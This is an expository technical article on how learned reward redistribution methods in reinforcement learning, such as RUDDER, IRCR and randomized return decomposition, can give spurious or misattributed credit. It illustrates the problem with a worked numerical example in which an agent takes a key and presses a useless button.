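# Spurious and misattributed credit in learned reward redistribution

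## What is learned reward redistribution, and when is its credit wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and may then receive a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end such as a finished game, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events that can affect an episode.

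In many tasks, the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of molecule design, where a program can measure the target property only after a series of modifications. The same delay occurs when training language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), a checker can score only the final answer, and standard training then spreads that score evenly over a text that may be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

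Spreading an episode's reward evenly across its steps gives many of them the wrong credit. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) reports on an agent early in its training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. About 65.3% of the steps in successful episodes did not meaningfully advance the task, while about 22.0% of the steps in failed episodes did. Training on the outcome alone encourages all of those unhelpful steps and discourages all of the useful ones in failed episodes.

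The underlying difficulty is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky raised in 1961: how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. The two textbook methods both suffer when rewards come late. Monte Carlo methods judge an action by everything that followed it in the episode, so luck and unrelated later actions add noise to the judgement. Temporal-difference methods estimate the value of each state from the value of the next one, so information about a final reward moves back one step at a time. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that in the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, a reward at the end of an episode of T steps needs T episodes to reach the first state.

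In learned reward redistribution, a model called the return predictor learns from finished episodes which states and actions go with high returns. An algorithm then uses the model to move the final reward to the earlier steps that seem to have earned it, and the agent trains on these redistributed rewards. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with the example of someone who repairs and sells pocket watches. The sales price is known, but the costs of repair and delivery are not, and the delivery costs come later. If the repairer counts a brand's average delivery cost at the moment of repair, they only need to average the immediate costs to learn whether that brand is worth repairing.

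### Two ways to learn a redistribution

RUDDER works with successive predictions. A network processes the episode in order, and after each step t it outputs a prediction g_t of the final return, based on the states and actions so far. The redistributed reward is the change in the prediction:

r_t = g_t − g_(t−1)

Suppose that the predictions after each of four steps are 3, 3, 8 and 7, and that the return is 7. With the prediction before the first step set to zero, the differences between successive predictions give redistributed rewards of 3, 0, 5 and −1. These add up to 7 because the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving only the last. Part of the 3 at the first step is the return of an average episode, which is credited to the first action because the predictions start from zero. If the last prediction differs from the true return, RUDDER adds the difference as a final reward, called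 the compensation term. This restores return equivalence, meaning that every policy keeps the same expected return.

RUDDER's network is an LSTM, which has an internal memory that can carry information across many steps. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, rebuilt the network for a watch-repair task and trained it on the squared error of the final prediction plus half the average squared error of the predictions at all steps. Only the second term directly pulls the intermediate predictions towards the return, which matters for redistribution because the credit consists of the differences between predictions.

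Arjona-Medina and colleagues also define an optimal redistribution. Their definition uses q(s, a), the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A redistribution is optimal if the expected reward at each step equals q at that step minus q at the previous step. At every step, the expected sum of later rewards is then zero, so the agent can evaluate an action by averaging its immediate reward.

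Later methods use the same construction without the original network. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes SPA-RL, a method for language-model agents in which a small network gives each intermediate state a progress score between 0 and 1, and a step's credit is the rise in that score. Ielanskyi and colleagues use the language model itself instead of an extra network. They split its reasoning into segments, compute the probability it assigns to the reference answer and to a reference solution after each segment, and derive each segment's credit from the changes in those probabilities.

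A different construction dispenses with running predictions and fits the step rewards directly. In the version that Ren and colleagues study, a network assigns a reward r̂(s, a) to every pair of state and action, and training adjusts the network until the rewards along an episode add up to its return R. In symbols, it minimises the average, over the recorded episodes, of

(R − [r̂(s_1, a_1) + r̂(s_2, a_2) + … + r̂(s_T, a_T)])²

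This assumes that the return is at least roughly a sum of separate contributions, as with the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes in a given time. Because the full sum takes a lot of computation for long episodes, Ren and colleagues estimate it from K randomly chosen steps, scaled up to the length of the episode. They prove that using this estimate is equivalent to adding a penalty on uneven rewards within an episode to the original objective. The penalty grows as K shrinks and vanishes when the sample covers every step, so K affects how evenly the credit spreads as well as the amount of computation. An earlier method, IRCR, spreads credit evenly by design and gives each state-action pair the average return of the episodes in which it occurred.

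The two constructions can assign quite different credit to the same event. With differences of predictions, an event gets credit only to the extent that it changes the network's prediction, so an event the network could already predict gets little. A fitted step reward assigns the same credit to the same state and action wherever they occur.

### What correct credit would be

An action deserves credit for the return if, and only if, changing the action would have changed the return, and the larger the change, the more credit it deserves. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a baseball player who wonders whether a win came from the morning's breakfast, from practice or from a pair of lucky socks. The socks deserve credit only if wearing other socks, with everything else the same, would have changed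 the score.

An action does not deserve credit merely because it is part of optimal behaviour. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a small decision tree in which the first action alone determines whether the agent reaches the rewarded square. Every later action on the branch that leads to the reward is optimal, but only because every alternative there is optimal too.

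The question "what would have happened otherwise?" needs two things spelled out. One is the alternative, which may be a particular other action or whatever the policy would usually do. The other is chance. Li and colleagues describe a one-step task in which a coin flip adds either 0 or 100 to the return and the action adds either 0 or 1. Returns range from 0 to 101, yet with the coin held fixed, switching the action from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 in every episode. Where nobody can hold chance fixed, the comparison has to be one of averages: the expected return with the action, minus the expected return with the alternative, starting from the same state. (Li and colleagues develop the idea into a set of formal criteria.)

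A redistribution can fail this standard in several ways. Spurious credit is reward given to a step that did not affect the return, such as putting on the socks. Missed credit is reward withheld from a step that did affect it, such as the practice. A step with a real effect can also receive credit of the wrong size or sign, as when a habit that slightly hurts a team earns a reward because winning teams tend to share it. These errors often occur together because the total reward is limited, so credit given to the socks leaves less for the practice. Missed credit may only slow learning, whereas credit of the wrong sign teaches the agent to favor harmful actions or avoid useful ones.

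### Why accurate prediction does not settle the matter

A return predictor can be accurate without having found the real causes of the return, because the training data give the return for each episode but not the reward for any single step. A thousand episodes of a thousand steps each supply only a thousand returns, from which the model has to derive up to a million step rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" for this reason, and warn that a solution may fit the returns well and still do little to guide the policy.

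More data would help with that, though only up to a point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what an observer could infer from the exact return of every possible episode. Their answer is that, even then, the reward of the steps that can actually occur remains open up to potential shaping. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero at the start and at the end of the episode, and adds to the reward of each step the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. (With discounting, the potential of the new state counts for a little less.)

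For example, a task might contain a worthless pebble, with a potential of 5 assigned to every state in which the agent holds it. Picking up the pebble then earns 5, which is subtracted at the end of the episode. Every return is unchanged, so a model with this reward has no prediction error, but it still gives the pebble spurious credit. A negative potential can similarly move a useful action's reward to the end of the episode. A larger negative potential makes the action look harmful when the agent takes it.

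Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because any reward it adds at one step is subtracted later in the episode. This ambiguity therefore need not mislead an agent that takes the whole episode into account. But it defeats the purpose of redistribution, which is to let the agent judge an action by its immediate reward.

Differences between predictions can also assign credit wrongly when the predictions are accurate. Li and colleagues observe that we credit a good grade to studying hard, not to turning over the returned test to see the grade. Suppose a return predictor's inputs cover only the lesson in which the teacher hands the tests back. The best prediction is the class average until a student turns the test over, and the student's actual grade afterwards. Both predictions are as accurate as the inputs allow, but their difference credits the grade's whole surplus over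 the average to turning over the test and none of it to studying. The credit can also have the wrong sign. If struggling students are the ones who sign up for extra tutoring, an accurate prediction falls when a student signs up, so the tutoring receives negative credit even if it raises the grade of everyone who attends.

Accurate prediction is enough for correct credit if the predictor's inputs contain the full state of the environment and its predictions equal the true expected return for every action in every state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the average redistributed reward for an action then equals q(s, a) minus an amount that depends only on the state. Two actions in the same state therefore differ in credit by exactly the difference in their expected returns, as correct credit requires. A network trained on a limited stock of episodes, often with partial observations,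 will seldom meet these conditions. The same paper lists "disturbing spurious reward signals" among the possible side effects of redistribution. Selvakumar describes RUDDER as a statistical solution that approximates the causal structure of a task without identifying it.

Pignatelli and colleagues give a practical reason for relying on statistics, which is that associations between actions and outcomes are comparatively easy to learn from experience, whereas causal influence is very hard to establish without experiments. They add that knowledge of associations alone is more brittle when the environment changes. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar problem with rewards that a model learns from comparisons between behaviours. The learned reward could appear close to the true one on the training data, yet agents that optimised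 it scored highly by the learned reward and poorly by the true one. Irrelevant features in the input made this markedly more likely. Those models learned from preferences rather than returns, so the result does not measure how often redistribution fails, but in both settings a model can fit the data without finding the cause.

### A key and a useless button

A small numerical example makes these errors easy to compute. In each episode an agent may take a key, and it may press a button. Let K = 1 if it takes the key and K = 0 if not, and let B = 1 if it presses the button and B = 0 if not. The key opens a door worth 10. The button opens nothing, and pressing it costs 1. At the end of the episode the agent receives the total,

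R = 10K − B

The recorded episodes come from a policy with particular habits. It takes the key in half of them. It presses the button in 90% of the episodes with the key and in 10% of those without. A hundred typical episodes therefore look like this:

| Key | Button | Episodes out of 100 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | pressed | 45 | 9 |
| taken | not pressed | 5 | 10 |
| not taken | pressed | 5 | −1 |
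| not taken | not pressed | 45 | 0 |

The average return is 4.5. Neither act causes the other, and a different policy could press the button without taking the key. Taking the key always raises the return by 10 and pressing the button always lowers it by 1, whatever the agent does with the other object. The correct credit, relative to leaving each alone, is therefore +10 for the key and −1 for the button.

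## Why do events that merely accompany success receive credit?

In the hundred episodes above, the average return is 8 when the agent presses the button and 1 when it does not. If a model's only input is B, the best fit by least squares is therefore

predicted return = 1 + 7B

This model gives a credit of 7 to an action that lowers the return by 1, and the mistake cannot be detected from its fit. The model explains 12.25 of the 21.25 variance in returns, or about 58%.

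The 7 has two parts. Pressing the button lowers the return by 1. But the agent also takes the key, which is worth 10, in 90% of the episodes with a press and only 10% of the others, which adds 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8. That 8 comes from a confounder, a factor that influences both an event and the return, so that the two go together without one causing the other. Here the confounder is the agent's routine, because whatever leads the agent to take the key in an episode usually leads it to press the button too. Recording more episodes of the same routine makes the estimate of 7 more precise but doesn't remove the confounding.

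Adding K as a second input solves the problem here, because the best fit to the same hundred episodes is then exactly 10K − B. In practice, the predictor may lack the input it needs, or the episodes may vary too little for the input to help.

### Where the confounding comes from

One source of these events is the agent's own habits. A policy repeats the same routine across episodes, including any parts that achieve nothing. If a game-playing agent happens to jump before it opens each door, a jump precedes every success that depends on a door.

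Misattributed credit can also come from information that the agent has and the predictor lacks. Suppose there is no key, and the door is open in half of the episodes. A lamp lights when the door is open, and the agent presses the button in 90% of the episodes with the lamp lit and in 10% of the rest. The returns are the same as in the table, with "lamp lit" in place of "key taken". If the designers leave the lamp out of the predictor's inputs, the best prediction any network can learn is 1 + 7B. To find the button's true effect without the lamp as an input, the agent would have to press the button at random in some episodes, regardless of the lamp. In those episodes, the average return is 1 lower with a press than without one.

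Pooling data from several policies can also create confounding, even if no single policy's data shows it. Training data often come from many versions of an agent. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020), for example, computes credit from a mixture of the agent's current and past policies. Suppose that a beginner takes the key in 10% of episodes and presses the button in 10%, while an expert does each in 90%, and that both players make the two choices independently. For either player alone, pressing the button lowers the average return by exactly 1. In a pool with equal numbers of episodes from both, however, 82% of the episodes with a press also include the key, compared with 18% of the episodes without one. The model with only B as input therefore gives the button a credit of −1 + 10 × 0.64 = 5.4. Experts do many things more often than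 beginners, and each of these, useful or not, is a sign that an expert probably played the episode. Adding the player's identity to the model's inputs would bring the button's credit back to −1.

### When the key and the button always go together

Now suppose that the agent always does both or neither, so that every return is 9 or 0. A model with one weight for each act, w_K and w_B, predicts all of these returns perfectly as long as

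w_K + w_B = 9

The true weights, 10 and −1, satisfy this, but so do 0 and 9, and −20 and 29. The weights are not identifiable, meaning no amount of such data can determine the true pair.

Training will still produce some pair of weights. Standard least-squares software returns the pair with the smallest sum of squares (the minimum-norm solution), which credits 4.5 to each act. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, reaches the same result in this model if both weights start at zero, because every update changes them equally. The way designers encode the inputs can also affect the split. If the button's input is 3 instead of 1 when the agent presses it, the same procedure credits 8.1 to the button and 0.9 to the key.

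This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues propose that an ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Potential shaping is therefore harmless when the use is to find an optimal policy. The split between key and button is not, because weights of 10 for the key and −1 for the button favor taking the key alone, while weights of 4.5 for each favor taking the key and pressing the button.

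### What behavior would reveal the true weights

If returns are exact, a single episode with the key alone is enough. Its return of 10 gives w_K = 10, so w_B must be −1. If returns are noisy, the agent needs many such episodes. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analyze this case. They describe each episode by a list d that counts how often each state-action pair occurred. In the example, counting only the two acts, d is (1, 1) for an episode with both and (1, 0) for an episode with the key alone. Their estimate of the step rewards is

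r̂ = A⁻¹ Σ dR, with A = Σ ddᵀ + λI

Both sums run over the recorded episodes, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that ensures A has an inverse.

With λ = 1 and a hundred episodes, half with both acts and half with neither, the formula gives 4.46 to each act, and more episodes only bring this closer to 4.5. For the hundred episodes in the table, ten of which have only one of the acts, it gives 9.04 to the key and −0.13 to the button. A thousand episodes in the same proportions give 9.89 and −0.90. Occasional exceptions to a habit are therefore enough to identify the weights, given sufficient data.

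The matrix A also helps choose the next experiment. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm for known environments adds a bonus to each policy's estimated return, proportional to √(dᵀA⁻¹d), where d now holds the policy's expected counts. After the hundred episodes in which the agent did both or neither, this quantity is 0.14 for doing both again and 0.71 for taking the key alone. The bonus therefore favors taking the key alone, which would separate the two weights.

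An agent can also plan its exploration in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) does this with E-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses the mix of policies that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ddᵀ. This eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. It is 0 when the key and the button always go together, and 0.05 for the policy in the table. The highest possible value is 0.5, which the agent reaches by taking only the key in half of the episodes and pressing only the button in the other half. If the returns are equally noisy, the policy in the table therefore needs ten times as many episodes as this optimal mix to estimate the difference between the weights equally well.

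The method requires that some mix of policies can separate the events. If taking the key always makes a click, no policy can separate the two or choose one without the other, so how credit is split between them does not affect which policy is best.

Du and colleagues also asked whether more frequent feedback would help. They divided each episode into equal segments and gave the agent the sum of the rewards in each. Using more segments hardly reduced regret, the return an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy. They attribute this to the agent needing only accurate estimates of an episode's total reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to large state spaces where the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

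These guarantees apply to agents that explore deliberately and compare the estimated totals of whole policies. They do not extend to a redistribution trained on whatever the agent happened to do, because the agent then learns from the separate step rewards. In that case, finer feedback can determine how to divide the credit. If an evaluator scored the contributions of the key and the button separately, the scores of 10 and −1 would give the correct division even for an agent that always does both.

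Feedback that only records success or failure makes the problem harder. In both papers' model of such feedback, the probability of success is a sigmoid function of the total reward, a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. The probability is 99.995% for a total of 10 and 99.988% for a total of 9. Pressing the button would turn a success into a failure in about 8 of 100,000 episodes with the key, so its penalty would be almost impossible to detect.

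### Spreading the return evenly

IRCR, the method of Gangwani and colleagues, makes no attempt to separate the contributions of different steps, since it credits each state-action pair with the average return of its episodes. (The method also rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves the proportions between differences in credit unchanged.) For the episodes in the table, the unscaled credits are:

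| Act | Credit under IRCR | Difference | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the key | 9.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| leave the key | −0.1 | | |
| press the button | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| leave the button | 1 | | |

The button's advantage of 7 is the same as in the model with B as its only input, even though the episodes also record the key. IRCR compares episodes with and without each act, one act at a time, so it never subtracts the key's contribution from the button's average. If the agent decided on the key and the button independently, the same comparisons would give the correct differences of 10 and −1, so all of IRCR's error in this example comes from confounding.

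In an example by Gangwani and colleagues, the credit depends on the policy that collected the data. An agent makes two choices, each between two options, and the return is 3 for one combination and 1 for the other three. If all four combinations are equally common, each choice in the best combination gets a credit of 2. If that combination makes up 70% of the data and the others 10% each, the credit rises to 2.75, although the task is the same. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that an unfortunate data-collecting policy could produce "deceptive" rewards and trap the agent in a poor solution, but they report no sign of this in their experiments.

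IRCR performed well in those experiments. On a simulated hopping robot whose reward was delayed to the end of the episode, the standard learning algorithm TD3 averaged 235 without redistribution and 2,981 with IRCR. Spreading reward evenly probably suits such tasks because a running or hopping robot earns its return through many similar steps, and no single action decides the outcome.

### Fitting the return from a sample of steps

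Least-squares decomposition fits all the step rewards jointly, so it can subtract the key's contribution from the button's. With the episodes in the table and the full sum over steps, it recovers the correct differences. Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, gives up some of this ability through its penalty on uneven rewards. If the method samples n of the episode's T steps, the penalty is

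T² × V × (1/n) × (1 − (n − 1)/(T − 1))

where V is the variance of the step rewards within an episode, averaged over episodes.

To see the effect on credit, suppose that an episode has ten steps, with the key at one, the button at another and nothing of interest at the remaining eight. Suppose also that the state at the button does not show whether the agent has the key. For the key and button habits in the table, the rewards that minimize the error plus the penalty give the following credit to each act, relative to leaving it alone:

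| Steps sampled out of 10 | Key | Button |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 7.69 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3.84 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Leaving out one step in ten is enough to turn the button's credit positive. Whenever the sample includes the button but not the key, the model has to predict the return without information about the key, and a positive reward for the button improves that prediction. A one-step sample can never include both, and the credits are then exactly a tenth of IRCR's differences. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a sample of 64, the credits are 0.57 for the key and 0.42 for the button.

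More episodes would not correct these numbers. Ren and colleagues' penalty is an average over episodes, just like the squared error, so the balance between the two stays the same however much data the agent collects. In Efroni and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the sums grow with every episode while λ stays fixed, so the data eventually outweigh λ.

The example is a hard case for the method because one action among ten earns the whole reward. Ren and colleagues regard the penalty as a way to choose smooth rewards from the many that fit the returns. They report that the penalty was crucial to performance on simulated robots, where smooth rewards are often a reasonable assumption. But in a task with a few decisive actions, this preference shifts credit from those actions to whatever usually accompanies them.

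### Modeling dependence and uncertainty

Two later methods treat the step rewards as random quantities, partly because rewards at successive steps are often similar. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, measured the correlation between rewards at consecutive steps in eleven simulated tasks. It was 0.92 for a hopping robot and 0.54 for a running one, but only 0.01 for an arm that reaches for a target. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, model this dependence with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the rewards of two state-action pairs correlate, typically based on how close the pairs are.

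Since nobody observes the step rewards, Xiao and Yu construct a target for each step i from the return R and the current predictions:

target for step i = R − (sum of the predicted rewards at all other steps)

Training then adjusts the predictions and the kernel to make these targets as probable as possible. Ordinary least-squares decomposition is the special case with no correlation between steps and no noise.

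The targets contain no new information about which step earned the return. Step i's target minus its predicted reward equals R minus the sum of all the predictions, which is the error for the whole episode and therefore the same at every step. If the predictions add up to the correct return in every episode, all of these errors are zero. The rest of the training objective depends only on the kernel and the noise. For an agent that always does both acts or neither, weights of 10 and −1, 4.5 and 4.5, or 0 and 9 are therefore equally probable under this objective. If the episode consists of only these two steps and the predictions are separate numbers that start at zero, training raises both equally and ends at 4.5 each.

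The kernel changes how much each step contributes to an update. Suppose one action occurs four times in an episode, in the same state, and a very different action occurs once. If each has its own entry in a table of rewards, a least-squares update changes the repeated action's entry four times as much as the other's. With a kernel whose noise variance is a tenth of its signal variance, the two entries change by nearly the same amount. This could help a rare, decisive action get its share of the credit, but it would help a rare, useless action just as much.

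The methods' estimates of uncertainty do not reveal the ambiguity either. In Xiao and Jiao's version, a network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward, and a step's training loss is lowest when the standard deviation equals the size of the prediction error. If the key and the button always go together, a model can predict every return without error, so its standard deviations shrink towards zero even if it divides the credit wrongly between the two acts. Unlike Efroni and colleagues' matrix, the standard deviations measure how well the model predicts, not how well the data separate the two acts. Xiao and Yu's agent also trains only on the predicted mean rewards, so the uncertainty gives it no incentive to try the key alone.

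Xiao and Yu tested their method on four simulated robots, with five runs for each, and reported higher returns than with IRCR or randomized return decomposition. The smoothest of the three kernels they tried worked best on three of the robots and worst on the fourth, a two-legged walker. The experiments did not include an event known to have no effect on the return, so the higher returns could reflect faster or more stable learning rather than a better ability to distinguish causes from events that merely accompany them.

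## How do later states and prediction errors take credit from the real cause?

A predictor can miss the real cause even without a confounder, because the effects of an action often stay visible long afterward. Most methods assume that the environment is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the last state must then reflect any earlier actions that contributed to that reward. A return predictor can predict the return from that state alone, so the earlier actions get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

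Suppose that each episode of the running example has ten steps. The agent decides about the key at step 2 and about the button at step 5, and the last state shows both choices. Here are two possible predictors on an episode in which the agent takes the key and presses the button, for a return of 9:

| Step | Event | Late predictor | Credit | Early predictor | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
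| 2 | takes the key | 4.5 | 0 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | presses the button | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | −0.1 |
| 10 | episode ends | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |

Both final predictions are exactly right. But the late predictor stays at the average return of 4.5 until the last state, so the whole difference between this episode's return and the average still arrives at step 10.

When the agent takes the key, the early predictor rises by 4.6 to 9.1 (10, minus a 90% chance of a press that costs 1). Leaving the key would have received a credit of −4.6, so the two choices differ in credit by 9.2. The difference is 0.8 short of 10 because a press is more likely in episodes with the key. Pressing the button receives 1 less credit than leaving it alone, which is correct.

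An error measure that covers only the final prediction cannot favor a predictor that uses the early cause over one that uses a later state containing the same answer, and the later state is often easier to learn from. In standard recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, the training signal weakens as it travels back to early inputs. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, such networks therefore learn to use the most recent inputs first and can get stuck relying on them. The LSTM's memory avoids this weakening, but the network can predict correctly without using that memory if the last state already contains the answer.

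### Replacing states with changes

One of RUDDER's remedies is to give the predictor the difference between each state-action pair and the one before it, instead of the pair itself. In the key example, a state variable might be 0 until the agent takes the key and 1 from then on. The difference is then 1 at the step where the agent takes the key and 0 at every other step. The last input no longer shows whether the agent has the key, so the predictor can predict the return only if it stores the event in memory when it happens. Storing the event changes the prediction, and that change becomes the credit for taking the key.

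The argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that no difference carries information about an earlier one, but often they aren't. If the door opens at step 9, that change occurs only in episodes with the key. A network could leave its prediction unchanged until then and still predict the return. Using up the key would give the same information, because the variable would drop from 1 back to 0. Taking differences removes only records that stay constant. A robot that gets a push at step 2 and keeps rolling has a new position at every later step, so each difference shows that the push occurred.

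The agent's own behavior also violates the assumption. An agent with the key walks towards the door, and in the recorded episodes it usually presses the button too. The difference input for the button at step 5 therefore predicts with 90% accuracy whether the agent took the key at step 2. Using difference inputs doesn't remove this kind of confounding.

For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the full current frame and the pixel differences between successive frames, so a key displayed on the screen would remain in the input after the agent took it. They attribute RUDDER's failure on the Atari basketball game Double Dunk to explaining away.

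### Training the network to predict early

Another remedy is to penalize late predictions directly. In the Atari version, the main loss is the squared error of the final prediction, (R − g_T)². The total loss also includes a tenth of the average squared error at all steps, the same kind of term as in Selvakumar's watch-repair network. In the ten-step example, averaged over the recorded episodes, this term adds 1.91 for the late predictor and 0.22 for the early one. The gap grows with the number of steps between the event and the end of the episode, so longer delays create stronger pressure to predict early.

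This loss works even if the network sees complete states, because the best prediction after the agent takes the key is 9.1 no matter how the inputs represent the key. But it cannot make predictions accurate before the decisive event. At step 1, the squared error averages 21.25 for any predictor.

Another loss trains a separate output to forecast, at each step, what the return prediction will be ten steps later. To forecast the jump at the end, the network must have the relevant information in memory ten steps earlier. This encourages it to store information early, but because the forecast has its own output, the return prediction could still change late.

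RUDDER also checks the predictor's quality before relying on its credit, but this check misses late prediction. On a scale where returns lie between −10 and 10, the redistributed reward's weight in the agent's updates is

1 − |R − g_T| / 2

with negative values set to 0. The original reward makes up the rest. Only the final prediction enters the formula, so the late predictor in the table gets the full weight of 1.

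Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose a correction for a predictor that remains late. A second model estimates κ, the expected sum of the redistributed rewards still to come, and each step receives the change in κ as an extra reward. For the late predictor, κ is 0 at step 1, 4.6 after the agent takes the key, 4.5 after it presses the button and 0 after the end. Adding these changes to the late predictor's credit gives exactly the early predictor's credit. The difficulty is learning κ, because the proposed method, temporal-difference learning, brings back the slow step-by-step learning that redistribution is meant to avoid.

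### Credit created by prediction errors

Early predictions bring a different problem. They contain errors, and when the error changes from one step to the next, the change becomes credit. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors and c the correlation between the errors at successive steps. At a step where nothing relevant happens, the true expected return stays the same, so the redistributed reward consists entirely of error. Its variance is s² + s² − 2cs², which gives a standard deviation of

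s·√(2(1 − c))

If the errors follow a normal distribution and s is 1, the consequences are:

| Correlation c | Standard deviation of the credit | Uneventful steps in 1,000 with a credit above 1 or below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 317 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0 |

A credit of this size matters because the true penalty for pressing the button is also 1. When the correlation is below 0.5, the differences are noisier than the predictions.

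More experience does not necessarily average these errors out. A trained network gives the same output for the same input, so a harmless step that gets 0.4 credit by mistake will get it every time the agent repeats the same history. The error changes only when the preceding events vary or the network receives more training.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues use this problem to argue for LSTMs over feedforward networks, which compute each prediction from the current state and action alone. They give three reasons. An LSTM can reuse stored information, which should make its errors smaller (a lower s). Its successive predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors should be similar and mostly cancel (a higher c). Finally, it changes its memory only on strong evidence that the expected return has changed, so an ordinary step should get no credit.

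The formula supports the emphasis on shared errors. An LSTM with errors twice as large as a feedforward network's would still produce less spurious credit if its correlation were 0.95 and the other network's were 0.7. The standard deviations of the spurious credit would be 0.63 for the LSTM and 0.77 for the feedforward network, taking the feedforward network's s as 1. The RUDDER paper reports that early attempts to use an LSTM's predictions directly as estimates of state value failed. In the paper's artificial tasks, RUDDER learned the solution while those predictions were still too inaccurate for that purpose. We would expect this if the errors were large but mostly shared between steps, although it does not compare an LSTM with a feedforward network.

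The size of the advantage should depend on the task. Successive frames of a game often differ by only a few pixels, so a feedforward network will tend to make similar errors on both. The correlation between its errors should drop where the view changes abruptly but the expected return doesn't, as when the agent walks into another room.

An LSTM also does not leave its memory unchanged by default, so its designers have to arrange this. In the Atari network, they started the input gates, which control how much enters the memory, at about 0.7% open. That network also cannot erase its memory, so tiny additions in the same direction could build up over a 512-step training sequence to 3.4 times the largest possible single input. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this build-up drift. It adds little credit at any one step, but the credit always has the same sign, whereas the formula assumes that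 errors are positive as often as negative.

Credit can also be wrong when noise is low. The late predictor gives no spurious credit between steps 2 and 9 because its prediction never changes, but for the same reason it gives the key no credit.

*RED* (2024) applies differences of predictions to the training of language models. It takes a reward model that scores complete answers, runs it on the unfinished answer after each token, and credits the token with the change in score. The reward model doesn't need retraining, which saves compute. But without an early-prediction loss to train its scores for unfinished text, their errors could be much larger than those for complete answers.

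### Attention weights as credit

Some methods avoid successive predictions and take credit from inside the network. In a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a mechanism called attention combines information from many steps into a weighted average,

α_1·v_1 + α_2·v_2 + … + α_T·v_T

where v_i is a list of numbers computed from step i, and the weights α_i are positive and add up to 1. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a Transformer to divide an episode's reward among its steps, and suggested that its attention could help identify the important ones.

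*Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, Marinier and colleagues) introduces SECRET, which uses attention weights as credit. At each step, a network uses the steps so far to predict whether the reward is positive, negative or zero. When it correctly predicts a nonzero reward, each earlier step receives a share of that reward equal to its attention weight. The credit affects the agent's training only through potential-based shaping, so wrong weights may slow learning but don't change the optimal policies.

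Ferret and colleagues also encountered explaining away. They observe that such models, when given complete states, concentrate on the current step because it already contains all the information needed for the prediction. They therefore cropped the view to a 3 × 3 window around the agent, which hides most of the record of earlier actions. Cropping can also hide a cause, which creates the same confounding as leaving the lamp out of the predictor's inputs.

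The main test was a grid world in which an agent loses a point if it collects a prize before activating every switch, so the true causes are known. In mazes that the network had not seen in training, on average 96% of the steps with an attention weight above 0.2 were switch activations (precision), and 94% of the switch activations had a weight above 0.2 (recall).

The test was favorable, however, because the 40,000 training episodes came from agents that moved at random, so useless actions did not routinely accompany success. In a three-dimensional task with keys and doors, random agents hardly ever reached the rewards, so Ferret and colleagues had to use episodes from a trained agent. The attention again clustered around the moments when the agent picked up a key. This task would also have tested confounding if the trained agent had habitually pressed a useless button.

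A step can receive high attention and still have little or no influence, even on the prediction. Suppose a network puts a weight of 0.9 on the button and 0.1 on the key, with v equal to 0 for the button and 90 for the key. The weighted average is 9, the correct return, and all of it comes from the key, but assigning credit in proportion to attention would give the button 90% of it. Attention weights are even harder to interpret in networks with several layers, because what the later layers hold at each step already includes information from other steps.

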